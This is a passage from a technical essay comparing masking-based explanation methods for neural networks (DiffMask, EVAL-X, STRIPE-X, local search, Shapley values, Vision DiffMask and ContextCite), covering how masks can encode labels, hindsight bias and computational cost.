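REAL-X also kept the deciding input every time on the three artificial datasets, but 3% to 11% of the inputs it selected were irrelevant, compared with 1% to 3% for INVASE.

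Two radiologists also ranked the masks for 50 chest X-rays by whether the kept regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X ranked best, with an average of 1.08, followed by BASE-X with 2.29. This shows that the masks were plausible to experts, but not that they were faithful to any network.

The exact figure of 11.4% for L2X means little, because an image with one pixel left is as far from EVAL-X's training data as from an ordinary classifier's. EVAL-X's training masks keep or drop each of the 784 pixels by coin flip, so nearly all of them keep between 340 and 445 pixels. The conclusion still holds, because no single pixel could support 96% accuracy. EVAL-X is easier to trust on the artificial data, where Jethani and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the 2,048 subsets of inputs and got scores close to those from EVAL-X.

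Hase and colleagues object that EVAL-X is not the model being explained, so its scores may not show whether an explanation is faithful to that model. Suppose the classifier that marks down every review naming a certain restaurant chain has exaggerated a weak tendency in the data. A mask that keeps only the name may be faithful to the classifier, but the name would be almost useless to EVAL-X, which is trained on the true labels.

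Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, distinguish explaining the data from explaining a model, which uses labels drawn from the model's own output. This answers only part of the objection, because the evaluator then learns the classifier's average output on real reviews that contain the kept words, which can differ from how the classifier uses those words. If reviews with the word "refund" usually contain harsh words too, the evaluator will predict "negative" from "refund" even if the classifier ignores it.

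Hase and colleagues prefer to train the classifier itself on masked text. Their masks are random, so the classifier can't learn a code from them. If the explanation method chose the masks, the classifier might learn one, as the predictor in L2X does.

### A definition of encoding

Puli and colleagues define encoding as a statistical dependence. Let v be the set of inputs that a mask keeps and a their values. The mask encodes if, for some v and a that occur with positive probability,

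P(y | x_v = a, the selector chose v) ≠ P(y | x_v = a).

A mask encodes the label when learning that the selector chose certain inputs changes the probability of the label, even for someone who already knows those inputs' values. A mask that always keeps the same positions cannot encode the label, and neither can one that keeps positions at random.

In one of their examples, each of three inputs a, b and c is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If c = 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9. If c = 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. Suppose a selector keeps only a when c = 1 and only b when c = 0. Given only that a = 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.7. But the selector keeps a only when c = 1, so knowing that it kept a raises the probability to 0.9. The mask therefore encodes extra information about the label by revealing the value of c, which determines whether the label depends on a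 or b but is not itself kept.

EVAL-X cannot be relied on to reject this mask. Its score is the average log-probability of the label given the kept values, which for this mask is

0.9 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.3 ≈ −0.44.

Always keeping a, which does not encode, scores −0.61, and always keeping c scores −0.69. Puli and colleagues prove that a mask with the best possible score never encodes, but reaching that score here requires keeping two inputs, c and whichever of a and b it points to. When the selector can keep only one input, the encoding mask scores highest. They found that REAL-X, limited to one input, produced this kind of mask at least 80% of the time in a simulation and on the whole dataset in a test with images of cats and dogs. REAL-X's success with the deciding input therefore depends on whether it can keep enough inputs.

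Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is a weight α, set to 20 in their experiments, times the average mutual information between the label and whether the selector chose v, given the kept values. In the example, I calculate that this mutual information is 0.10 nats, so the score falls from −0.44 to about −2.5, far below that of either constant mask.

At this weight, any mask that encodes more than about 0.035 nats scores below −0.69, the score for guessing between two equally common labels. Masks that encode less can still score above that. The penalty also magnifies estimation errors, so overestimating the mutual information by 0.02 nats lowers a harmless mask's score by 0.4.

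The definition of encoding is so strict that even the right mask can meet it. In the digit task, the right mask for the question of whether there are more 8s than 1s keeps every 8 and every 1. Suppose it keeps 8, 8 and 1 in a six-digit sequence. In the test data, each digit had a 50% chance of being one of the two query digits. If 8s and 1s are equally likely, these three values alone give a probability of about 0.66 that the answer is yes, because the other three positions might hold more 1s than 8s. If we also know that the mask keeps every 8 and 1, the answer is certainly yes. The mask therefore encodes, and it would avoid this only if it also kept the irrelevant digits. A reader who knows the rule behind the mask is not misled, so a positive result is a reason to examine what the mask leaves out, not to reject it automatically.

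The omission is more serious in an experiment by Puli and colleagues on the language model Llama 3. Each review had the form "My day was … and the movie was …", with an adjective in each gap. A second sentence either ended the review or told the reader to reverse the adjectives. The researchers asked the model for the sentiment towards the film and all the words on which it had based its answer. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

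### A probe trained against a fixed model

DiffMask gives the masked text to the classifier under study, whose weights do not change. This blocks the main route to encoding. In the example with ten positions, the classifier has never learned that a value at position 3 means class 3, so its output would not match the original and the mask would violate the fidelity constraint. (The baseline vector does train along with the probe, and one that favours "positive" allows a one-bit code in which an empty mask means "positive".)

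The probe can still learn how the classifier responds to fragments. Puli and colleagues give an extreme example with an evaluator that makes mistakes. Two of its inputs are pure noise, but it always predicts 1 when it receives only the first and 0 when it receives only the second. A selector that knows the label can get a perfect score by keeping only the first noise input when the label is 1 and only the second when it is 0.

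A classifier that has never trained on fragments may well respond to them oddly, like the SQuAD model that kept its answer when the question was reduced to "did". Suppose a sentiment classifier outputs 0.9 for a text with only "the" left and 0.1 for one with only a comma left. A probe that has access to the prediction could keep "the" in positive reviews and a comma in negative ones. Training the probe on many texts would not prevent this, because the rule works for all of them.

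Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) show in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* how easy it is to find such fragments. They take the label that a classifier predicts for a film review, then query a fixed EVAL-X network for any single word that makes it output the same label. With direct access to the evaluator, the chosen words score as well as the classifier does on full reviews. Without access, they chose words using four substitute evaluators trained from different random seeds. These words gave 84.0% accuracy under the real evaluator, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on full reviews. This is the closest evidence on encoding with a fixed model, but it comes from a deliberate search that starts from the label, whereas DiffMask's probe has to predict the mask from hidden states.

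As with hindsight bias, the risk depends on the layer. At the embeddings, the probe must treat "the" the same way in positive and negative reviews, but in the upper layers it may be able to read the prediction and select a fragment that matches it.

It is harder to stop masks from omitting deciding inputs, because this can happen without a code or a quirk. For example, a classifier that correctly interprets the review "My day was hollow and the movie was resplendent. Oh wait, reverse the adjectives." outputs "negative". It would probably also output "negative" for "hollow" alone, so a mask that keeps only this word satisfies even a tight margin. At the embeddings, the probe cannot determine which adjective applies to the film. If it keeps both, it must also keep the correction to preserve the output. Once the hidden state at "hollow" encodes that the word applies to the film, the probe can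 drop the correction.

A tight margin does help when the kept input is weak evidence by itself. In the example with a, b and c, suppose a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, and the classifier handles missing inputs perfectly. Its output is 0.9 on the full input and 0.7 on a alone, a divergence of 0.12 nats. The mask can therefore keep a and omit c if the margin is 0.2, but has to keep both a and c if it is 0.03. Even an empty mask satisfies a margin of 0.5, which De Cao and colleagues used for sentiment.

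A developer can also deliberately build a model that responds to masks. Hsia and colleagues wrapped a sentiment classifier in a program that detects whether a text is complete, contains only the highlighted words or lacks them. The program passes complete texts to the classifier as usual and gives the other two kinds whatever output makes the explanation score best. For explanations based on attention, the comprehensiveness score rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and explanations for complete texts stayed the same. Even randomly highlighted words then scored better than the best explanations did without the wrapper. An auditor who tests someone else's model by masking its inputs has to consider that the model may be built this way.

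### Tests that would detect encoding

Checking that the masked text preserves the prediction does not detect a mask that encodes the answer, because a mask that does this successfully also preserves the prediction. Training a new model on the masked texts does not detect it either, since the new model can learn the code. ROAR, which retrains a model without the highlighted inputs and measures how poorly it performs, also fails. In the image experiment by Puli and colleagues, ROAR gave two encoding masks the same score as the correct one.

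A quick test for codes based on position is to keep the mask fixed, replace each kept word with a neutral word from another text, and run the classifier again. If the output still matches the original, the content of the kept words did not preserve it. This test would detect the selector with ten positions, but not the mask that keeps only "hollow", because replacing that word changes the output.

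To check for omitted inputs, one can do the reverse by changing only the words outside the mask and running both the classifier and the probe again. If the prediction and the mask both change, something outside the original mask influenced both. Llama 3 failed such a test. For one review it selected "hollow", but when an instruction to reverse the adjectives replaced the second sentence, it selected "resplendent". The test needs no training, but someone has to think of the right change.

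To estimate the mutual information in STRIPE-X without choosing changes by hand, one can train a classifier to predict the selector's choice from the kept words, with and without the model's output as an extra input, and measure how much the output improves the predictions. This works best when the same few masks recur, and Puli and colleagues used only the five most common selections in the Llama experiment. In ordinary reviews of different lengths, nearly every mask may be unique, leaving little data for the estimate.

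To test whether a mask relies on quirks of the original classifier, one can give the masked texts to a second classifier trained the same way from another random seed. If the two classifiers' outputs differ much more on the masked texts than on the full ones, the mask probably relies on such a quirk. Agreement is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the words that Hsia and colleagues chose with substitute evaluators often worked on the real evaluator too.

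With DiffMask, one can also compare the masks from different layers. If a word such as "reverse" stays in the mask until the layer where the prediction becomes readable and then drops out, the upper layer's mask may have omitted an input that determined the prediction. The word may also have become irrelevant for good reasons, as "Santa Clara Marriott" did in the question about the Broncos. One can distinguish these cases by changing the word and running the classifier again. Replacing the hotel's name should not change the answer, while deleting the instruction to reverse the adjectives should flip the sentiment.

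## Learned masks compared with other removal methods

DiffMask is one of many methods that explain a prediction by removing inputs. Some of them search for a new mask for every input, others train a network to predict one, and some add blur or noise instead of removing inputs completely. The methods differ by orders of magnitude in the computation they need, and a low score means different things in different methods. Published comparisons have not settled which method is best, partly because methods tend to do better on scores close to what they optimise.

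### Masks fitted to one image

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, fitted a mask to a single image by gradient descent. Each point of the image gets a value m between 0 and 1, and where m is low, blur, noise or a constant colour takes over. They describe two versions. The preservation game minimises

λ‖m‖₁ − f_c(masked image),

where f_c is the score for class c and ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask values. It looks for a small region that is enough for the class. The deletion game minimises λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(masked image), so it looks for a small region whose removal makes the score collapse. On the restaurant review, the first would keep one positive word and the second would remove both.

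*Explaining by Removing* points out that the sum of the mask values is a proxy for the number of kept pixels. The two can differ a lot. A hundred pixels kept at 0.01 add the same penalty as one pixel kept in full, whereas DiffMask's L₀ penalty would be a hundred times larger for the hundred pixels than for the one.

A mask fitted to one image can also exploit quirks of the network. One early mask added swirls along the rim of a cup so that the network no longer recognised it, and another added sharp artefacts to the sky instead of deleting a pole. Fong and Vedaldi made this harder by learning a coarse mask of 28 × 28 values and enlarging it, penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring points, and shifting the image randomly by a few pixels during the optimisation. These remedies would suit text less well than images, because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, whereas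 a single "not" can matter far more than the words beside it.

A learned mask is easy to test by blurring the region it identifies. In a picture of a truck, blurring a box chosen with the help of the learned mask substantially lowered the probability of "truck". Another attribution method highlighted the back bumper, but blurring a box there raised the probability from 0.717 to 0.850.

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object to the weight λ because area and class score have no common unit, which leaves no clear way to compare masks made with different weights. They fix the area instead and look for the mask of that area with the highest class score. To enforce the area, they sort the mask values and penalise their squared distance from a list of zeros followed by ones. With four pixels, an area of 50% and mask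 values of 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the sorted list is (0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.9), the target is (0, 0, 1, 1), and the penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.15. The penalty also pushes the mask values towards 0 and 1.

Fong and colleagues repeat the optimisation for six areas between 5% and 80% and report the smallest area at which the masked image's class score is at least as high as the full image's. For a picture of a porcupine, a mask that kept about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole picture. They read such a mask as evidence that no smaller one would match the full image's score. That follows only if the optimisation finds the best mask for each area, which gradient descent cannot guarantee. The six areas also leave gaps. If 10% fails and 20% passes, the minimum could be 11%.

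### Predicting the mask, or adding noise

Dabkowski and Gal's real-time saliency method, also from 2017, trains a second network to predict the mask, so a new image takes a single pass. It combines the two games described above by rewarding a high class score for the kept region and a low one for the rest. The method is amortised, like DiffMask, but its masking network receives the whole image and the class to be explained, so it lacks the restriction that DiffMask uses to guard against hindsight bias.

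The methods of Schulz and colleagues (2020) mix a hidden state with random noise ε that has the mean and variance typical of its layer:

ĥ = zh + (1 − z)ε.

Where DiffMask counts open gates, these methods penalise the information that gets through. For a single number that lies r standard deviations from its mean, the penalty is the KL divergence between the mixture and pure noise,

−ln(1 − z) + ((1 − z)² + z²r²)/2 − 1/2.

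The KL divergence is zero at z = 0. With r = 1, it is 0.44 nats at z = 0.5 and 2.21 nats at z = 0.9, and it grows without limit as z approaches 1. The Per-Sample Bottleneck fits the values of z to one input, while the Readout Bottleneck predicts them with a trained network.

Guan and colleagues (2019) add noise to the word embeddings and learn how much can be added to each word before a chosen hidden state changes noticeably. A word gets a low score if a lot of noise can be added to it. The method never removes a word completely, so a low score shows that the hidden state is insensitive to noise in that word, not what would happen if the word were absent.

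De Cao and colleagues tested this method and the Per-Sample Bottleneck on the question about where the Broncos practiced. Both attributed the prediction mostly to the answer, "Stanford University", much as exact erasure did. De Cao and colleagues blame this on fitting each explanation to a single example.

### Local search and averages over many removals

Search needs no gradient. The parallel local search that Hase and colleagues introduced looks for the best set of k words as follows.

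1. It keeps k words at random, runs the model and records the score.
2. It swaps a kept word for a removed one, and goes on swapping until it has a set that it has not tried before.
3. It moves to the new set only if the score improves.
4. It repeats the last two steps until it has used 100 runs.

Ten such searches run in parallel and share a list of the sets already tried, for 1,000 runs in total. Because the search can restore deleted words, it can escape some local optima where greedy deletion gets stuck. In "great, not bad", for example, it can find "great" at k = 1 without first passing through a worse pair.

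Other methods score each word by its average effect over many removals instead of searching for a best set. A word's Shapley value is the change in output when the word is added to the text, averaged over every order in which the words could be added. In the restaurant review, "delicious" adds 0.44 if it is added before "charming" and 0.01 if it is added after, so each word has a value of 0.225. LIME, a method from 2016, fits a linear model to the outputs on randomly shortened texts. If it is fitted to the four combinations of keeping or removing the two positive words, all weighted equally, it also gives each word 0.225. Leave-one-out gave each word 0.01, and the smallest sufficient set omitted one of them.

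Averaging also helps with the digit task. Suppose a perfect model outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no, a removed digit counts as neither an 8 nor a 1, and the sequence is again 8, 3, 8, 1, 8, 1. I calculate a Shapley value of 0.53 for each 8, −0.30 for each 1 and zero for the 3. The negative values show that the 1s counted against the answer, which the smallest sufficient set does not show. Calculating them requires no probe or training.

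De Cao and colleagues did not include Shapley values in their test on digits. They mention several methods derived from Shapley values and call them architecture-specific, but a version that samples random orders needs only the model's outputs. Their test therefore shows that amortisation can avoid hindsight bias, but not that it is the only way to do so. Averaging also has weaknesses. It depends on the output for many odd fragments, so a poor replacement for removed words does more harm, and a word that raises the output in some contexts and lowers it in others can end up near zero.

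### The methods side by side

| Method | What it optimises | Fitted to | What selects the inputs | Replacement | Meaning of a zero score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful perturbation (preservation game) | Small area, high class score | One image | Gradients for that image | Blur, noise or a constant colour | Fully perturbed while the class score stayed high |
| Extremal perturbation | Highest class score for a fixed area | One image | Gradients for that image | Blur | Outside the best region found for that area |
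| Real-time saliency | High score for the kept part, low for the rest | A dataset | A network that receives the image and the class | Blur or coloured noise | The network predicts that the class does not need it |
| Per-Sample Bottleneck | Prediction kept, little information passed | One input | Gradients for that input | Noise | No information passed |
| Readout Bottleneck | The same | A dataset | A network that reads later layers too | Noise | No information passed |
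| Guan and colleagues | Most noise that a hidden state tolerates | One input | Gradients for that input | Noise added to the word | High tolerance for noise |
| Parallel local search | Best score for k words | One input | The model's outputs | Hiding from attention | Outside the best set found |
| Shapley values | Nothing, they are averages | One input | The model's outputs | Any fixed stand-in | Effects that average to zero |
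| DiffMask | Fewest words within a margin | A dataset | A probe that reads each word's embedding and hidden state | Learned baseline vector | Gate closed in almost every draw |

(L2X and INVASE are missing because they pass the masked input to a new predictor.)

DiffMask's training kept the masked model's outputs close to the original outputs only on average. A near-zero attribution therefore gives a weaker guarantee than De Cao and colleagues suggest when they write that it very clearly means the model does not use the state for its prediction.

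For all the mask methods in the table, a zero also means that the input was removed together with every other input outside the mask. If a mask keeps "delicious" and drops "charming", the zero for "charming" depends on "delicious" being present. Only Shapley values include cases where "delicious" is removed in their average.

### The cost of one explanation and of 100,000

We can compare the methods' compute by counting passes through the model, where a forward pass and a backward pass each count as one. Training takes the largest share of DiffMask's compute. De Cao and colleagues trained the sentiment probe for 100 epochs on 8,544 sentences, or 854,400 training steps if each sentence is counted separately. Each step needs a forward pass on the full sentence, another on the masked sentence and one backward pass, so training takes about 2.56 million passes. After training, each explanation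 takes one pass.

| Method | Passes for one input | Passes for 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy removal, 25 tokens, worst case | 325 | 32.5 million |
| Meaningful perturbation, 300 steps | 600 | 60 million |
| Per-Sample Bottleneck, 500 steps | 1,000 | 100 million |
| Parallel local search | 1,000 | 100 million |
| Extremal perturbation, 1,600 steps at six areas | 19,200 | 1.92 billion |
| DiffMask, including training | 2.56 million | 2.66 million |

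The probe takes over 2,500 times as many passes as parallel local search to explain one sentence, but only about a thirty-eighth as many to explain 100,000. The totals are equal at around 2,570 sentences, or 3,420 if a backward pass counts double. Checking every mask with a second run would add only 100,000 passes. Failed training runs would add more, but even ten full runs would take under 26 million passes.

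The number of passes is only a rough measure of computing time, since models differ in size and some methods can process many masks at once. Hase and colleagues also report running times on one graphics card. For their longest texts, which describe the findings of medical trials, parallel local search took five hours for 500 explanations, or 36 seconds each. At that rate, 100,000 explanations would take about six weeks. For the same 500, integrated gradients took 11 hours and a single gradient per text took two and a half minutes.

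Amortisation can reduce accuracy. *Efficient XAI Techniques* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of faster explanation methods, compares ways of estimating Shapley values for tabular census data with 13 features.

| Estimator | Seconds per explanation | Error | Time for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, 4,000 permutations | 0.9869 | 0.0021 | 27 hours |
| SHEAR, faster but not amortised | 0.0141 | 0.0019 | 24 minutes |
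| CoRTX, amortised | 0.00015 | 0.0070 | 15 seconds |

The amortised estimator was by far the fastest, but its error was more than three times as large, and the times exclude its training. SHEAR was seventy times faster than SHAP with no loss of accuracy, so amortisation may not be worth it for a small table, though a text of several hundred words is a harder case.

### Which method finds the best sets

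Hase and colleagues compared eight methods on five datasets, allowing each method about 1,000 passes per explanation. They used the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores introduced at the start, averaging each drop in confidence over four budgets. For sufficiency, where lower is better, the explanation may keep 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. For comprehensiveness, where higher is better, 95%, 90%, 80% or 50% of the words must stay. A negative sufficiency score means the model was more confident with only the kept words than with the full text.

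The table gives sufficiency and then comprehensiveness, in percentage points, for classifiers that Hase and colleagues had also trained on masked text. Gradient search fits random gates to each text separately.

| Dataset | LIME | Gradient search | Random search | Parallel local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 27.1 / 75.3 | 34.0 / 49.4 | 15.4 / 84.6 | 14.2 / 86.2 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | −1.6 / 36.3 | 1.7 / 17.7 | −2.5 / 31.6 | −3.5 / 47.8 |
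| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | −14.9 / 34.0 | −7.6 / 18.1 | −12.7 / 26.5 | −20.3 / 38.7 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.4 / 22.1 | 2.6 / 11.4 | −1.2 / 18.8 | −3.7 / 24.1 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | −5.9 / 28.6 | −0.7 / 11.4 | −6.0 / 22.2 | −9.8 / 27.0 |

Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search, which tries sets at random and keeps the best. When standard classifiers are included, it had the best sufficiency in all ten comparisons and the best comprehensiveness in nine. Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine out of ten.

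The benefit of a better search depends on the length of the text and the number of passes allowed. On film reviews short enough for exhaustive search, random search reached a comprehensiveness of 56.11 for standard classifiers, against a maximum of 56.29. When the four set sizes had to share 1,000 passes, search methods beat LIME in 15 of 24 comparisons, and LIME won eight, mostly on comprehensiveness.

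Gradient search is the most similar of these methods to a learned mask, and it did worse than random search in all 20 comparisons. This seems to conflict with the results for DiffMask's gates, which found an optimal mask for a third of short sentences when De Cao and colleagues fitted them to each sentence separately. But the two methods had different objectives. Gradient search pushed the expected number of kept words towards 5% of the text, even though the scores also allowed 10%, 20% and 50%, and its settings were tuned on only one dataset.

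The comparison includes no trained masker. Hase and colleagues say that one did far worse than the other methods in early experiments, so they excluded the whole category, including DiffMask. They suggest that learning to map inputs to good explanations may be hard. They give no figures for those experiments, so the result is weak evidence about DiffMask specifically.

### Why the score cannot settle the dispute over hindsight bias

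A low sufficiency score from DiffMask would be hard to interpret, because exhaustive search always gets the lowest possible score, however the model reached its output. For a budget of k words, it tries every set of k words and picks the one with the smallest drop in confidence, so no other method can score better. Parallel local search approximates the same optimum.

The digit task shows which attributions score well. For the sequence 8, 3, 8, 1, 8, 1 and the same perfect model, the four budgets allow one, one, two and three of the six digits. A faithful attribution gives equal credit to all three 8s and both 1s, so we break the ties at random in this example.

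| Digits kept | Search keeps | Drop | Chance of yes with equal credit | Expected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 8, 8 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 8, 8, 8 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Counting the first row twice, search scores a perfect 0 and the faithful attribution scores 0.45.

Comprehensiveness does not correct this. Its four budgets allow the removal of zero, zero, one and three digits. Removing a single 8 creates a tie and changes the answer to no, while removing 1s can never do so. A search that maximizes comprehensiveness therefore also picks only 8s and scores 0.5, compared with 0.325 for equal credit. Shapley values also rank the three 8s first, so they match search on both scores. The informative part of the Shapley values, the negative values for the 1s, affects neither score.

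Hase and colleagues respond to the charge of hindsight bias by arguing that if the best solution to an optimisation problem is unsatisfactory, the problem is the objective, not the search. De Cao and colleagues want to find the inputs that the model used, but they do not define "used" formally. Given a formal definition, one can search for explanations that meet it.

This is a fair defence of search, but it implies that erasure's objective may be the wrong one. DiffMask changes the outcome by limiting what its probe can read, which defines "used" only indirectly. A formal definition would be easier to examine. One candidate is the stricter rule from work on decomposing weights, which requires the output to stay the same when any of the removed inputs are restored. Local search could optimise for that rule, but it would need more runs per candidate, and the rule would still allow it to drop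 the 1s.

Within these limits, the scores can still show that a mask fails at its own task, if the kept words do not preserve the prediction. They can also be used to compare two algorithms that solve the same erasure problem.

### DiffMask for images

*VISION DIFFMASK* (Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos et al., 2023) adapted the method to vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. The design is close to the original but uses a tighter margin of 0.1 nats.

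Nalmpantis and colleagues used a task with a known answer. They trained a transformer to count the red patches in a 3 × 3 grid whose other patches had random colours from a set of six, and it was right every time. They accept two masks as good explanations, one that keeps exactly the red patches and one that keeps exactly the others, since the number of red patches is nine minus the rest. They report that their method always gave one of the two, while attention rollout, Grad-CAM and a 2021 method by Chefer and colleagues sometimes gave neither. They support this with example images but give no success rate.

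The replacement probably determines which of the two answers appears. The mask has to keep the red patches if the transformer treats the learned baseline vector as "not red", and the other patches if it treats the vector as red. A heatmap showing only blue and green patches would confuse anyone who did not know this.

The task also cannot detect hindsight bias. Its output is a count of red patches, so removing any red patch changes it. If the replacement is not red, the smallest sufficient set therefore contains every red patch, and exact erasure would pass the test. The digit and coloured-edge tasks are harder to pass because their output is only a comparison, which stays the same when much of the evidence is removed.

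On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Nalmpantis and colleagues removed more and more of each image and measured the area under the resulting curves. The positive test removes the most important parts first, so the prediction should change quickly. The negative test removes the least important first, so it should hold. (The main text of the paper gives the two orders the other way round, but its appendix and the directions marked in its results table agree with the description here.)

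| Area under the curve | Vision DiffMask | Grad-CAM | Attention rollout | Chefer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test, divergence (higher is better) | 39.3 | 43.6 | 23.5 | 50.5 |
| Positive test, accuracy (lower is better) | 12.9 | 12.6 | 18.8 | 9.8 |
| Negative test, divergence (lower is better) | 17.4 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 31.2 |
| Negative test, accuracy (higher is better) | 21.8 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 17.1 |

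Vision DiffMask came first on both negative measures and third on both positive ones. Nalmpantis and colleagues attribute the weaker positive results to its scores being nearly all-or-nothing. If the mask keeps an entire aeroplane, it does not rank the parts, so the first patch removed is a roughly random piece of the aeroplane. A method that scores the fins highest removes them first, which damages the prediction more.

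Vision DiffMask's wins need the same caution as those of local search. The negative test measures whether the output is preserved when low-scoring patches are removed, which is almost exactly what Vision DiffMask is trained for. The positive test requires a ranking of the evidence, which Vision DiffMask's objective does not reward.

Even with the best settings, training converged from some random starts and not from others. If the gates removed too much at the start, λ could fall to zero, and the mask would then remove the whole image. If they removed too little, λ could rise until preserving the output outweighed everything else. The final settings began with about 30% of each image masked. Training on CIFAR-10 took ten hours on one graphics card. Chuang and colleagues put SHAP's time at about 27 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, so on comparable hardware SHAP would cover roughly 1,300 images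 in ten hours.

### Inputs on which a trained explainer fails

An amortised explainer can be accurate on average but badly wrong on some inputs. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives the example of a pizza review that a model classified as negative. A slow, accurate estimate of the Shapley values highlighted "not amazing", but the amortised explainer missed that phrase and highlighted "Better than".

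Their remedy is to find the inputs where the explainer is likely to fail and use more computation on them. They tried two ways of finding these inputs. One measures disagreement among 20 explainers trained from different random seeds, and the other trains a separate network to predict the explainer's error. The table gives the mean squared error against accurate Shapley values, first for all inputs and then for the half rated least likely to fail.

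| Dataset | All inputs | Safest half |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| News (popularity of articles) | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Yelp (reviews) | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Toxigen (toxic text) | 0.032 | 0.007 |

For the two text classifiers, the predicted error separated good from bad explanations almost as well as the true error would have. The improvement on News was small.

Inputs that look unsafe get a second estimate from randomly sampled orders, and the final explanation is a weighted average of this estimate and the amortised one. The weight comes from separate data and depends on how unsafe the input looks. On News and Toxigen, the second estimate was worse than the amortised one, so replacing the amortised estimate increased the error, but averaging the two reduced it. When a fifth of the Yelp reviews were given averaged explanations, the worst 4% of explanations agreed better with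 the accurate ranking than the worst 10% had before. For the pizza review, the error fell from 0.31 to 0.07.

The extra computation is moderate. Sampling 12 orders of a 100-token review takes 1,201 runs. If a fifth of the reviews need it, this adds an average of about 240 runs per review, roughly a quarter of what local search uses.

Running the model on the masked text shows whether a learned mask preserves the prediction, so this check needs no second network. Repairing a mask that fails the check is harder. Monteiro Paes and colleagues train their explainer to imitate Shapley values, so they know what it should have produced. DiffMask has no such target, and its mask is meant to differ from the best mask for a single text. Running a new search on the failed texts would bring back hindsight bias for those texts. It may be safer to start from the probe's mask and only restore words, in order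 of their gate probabilities, until the output is within the margin. This repair would not detect a mask that preserves the output but omits something the model used.

### Attribution for large language models

With a large language model, users usually want to know which parts of a long prompt led to a response. The response is a sequence of tokens rather than one label, so small changes add up. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token comes to 2 nats over 200 tokens, so a fixed margin such as 0.5 would be far stricter for long responses than for short ones. Many commercial models also don't give users the hidden states and gradients that DiffMask needs.

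ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) needs only the probability that the model assigns to its original response. It divides the context into sources, such as sentences, removes random subsets of them and measures how this probability changes. It then fits a linear model that predicts the change based on which sources were present, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. Each remaining weight is the attribution score for one source.

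This linear method is closer to LIME and Shapley values than to erasure. Like them, it can give positive weights to two sentences that are each enough to support the response, while the smallest sufficient set would include only one. But a linear model cannot represent interactions between parts of the input. In the film review that ends with an instruction to reverse the adjectives, the instruction's effect depends on which adjectives are present, so no single weight can express it. *SPEX* looks for such interactions explicitly.

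*Learning to Attribute with Attention*, by Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), uses removals only during training. It treats each head's attention to a source as a feature and learns how much to weight each head from the measured effects of removals on many examples. The method can then explain a new response from its attention weights, without any removals. As in DiffMask, training takes a lot of compute, but each explanation afterwards takes little.

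DiffMask learns to find the fewest words that preserve an output, so training rewards a probe that can detect the answer for dropping redundant evidence. A method trained to predict the effects of random removals isn't rewarded for this, because leaving out a source that mattered increases its error. It can therefore use every layer of the model with less risk of hindsight bias. It still has other problems that come from the removals it learns from, including the choice of what replaces the removed input.

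Whether training saves computation depends on how many passes the alternative needs. Local search used 1,000 passes on a short sentence, but a prompt divided into sentences has far fewer parts than one divided into words, so it may need fewer passes. If 32 random removals were enough to explain each response, the 2.56 million passes used in DiffMask's sentiment training could instead explain about 80,000 responses. A company that explains every answer from a busy service would soon exceed that number, but an auditor with a few hundred suspicious responses would need fewer passes by running the removals directly.
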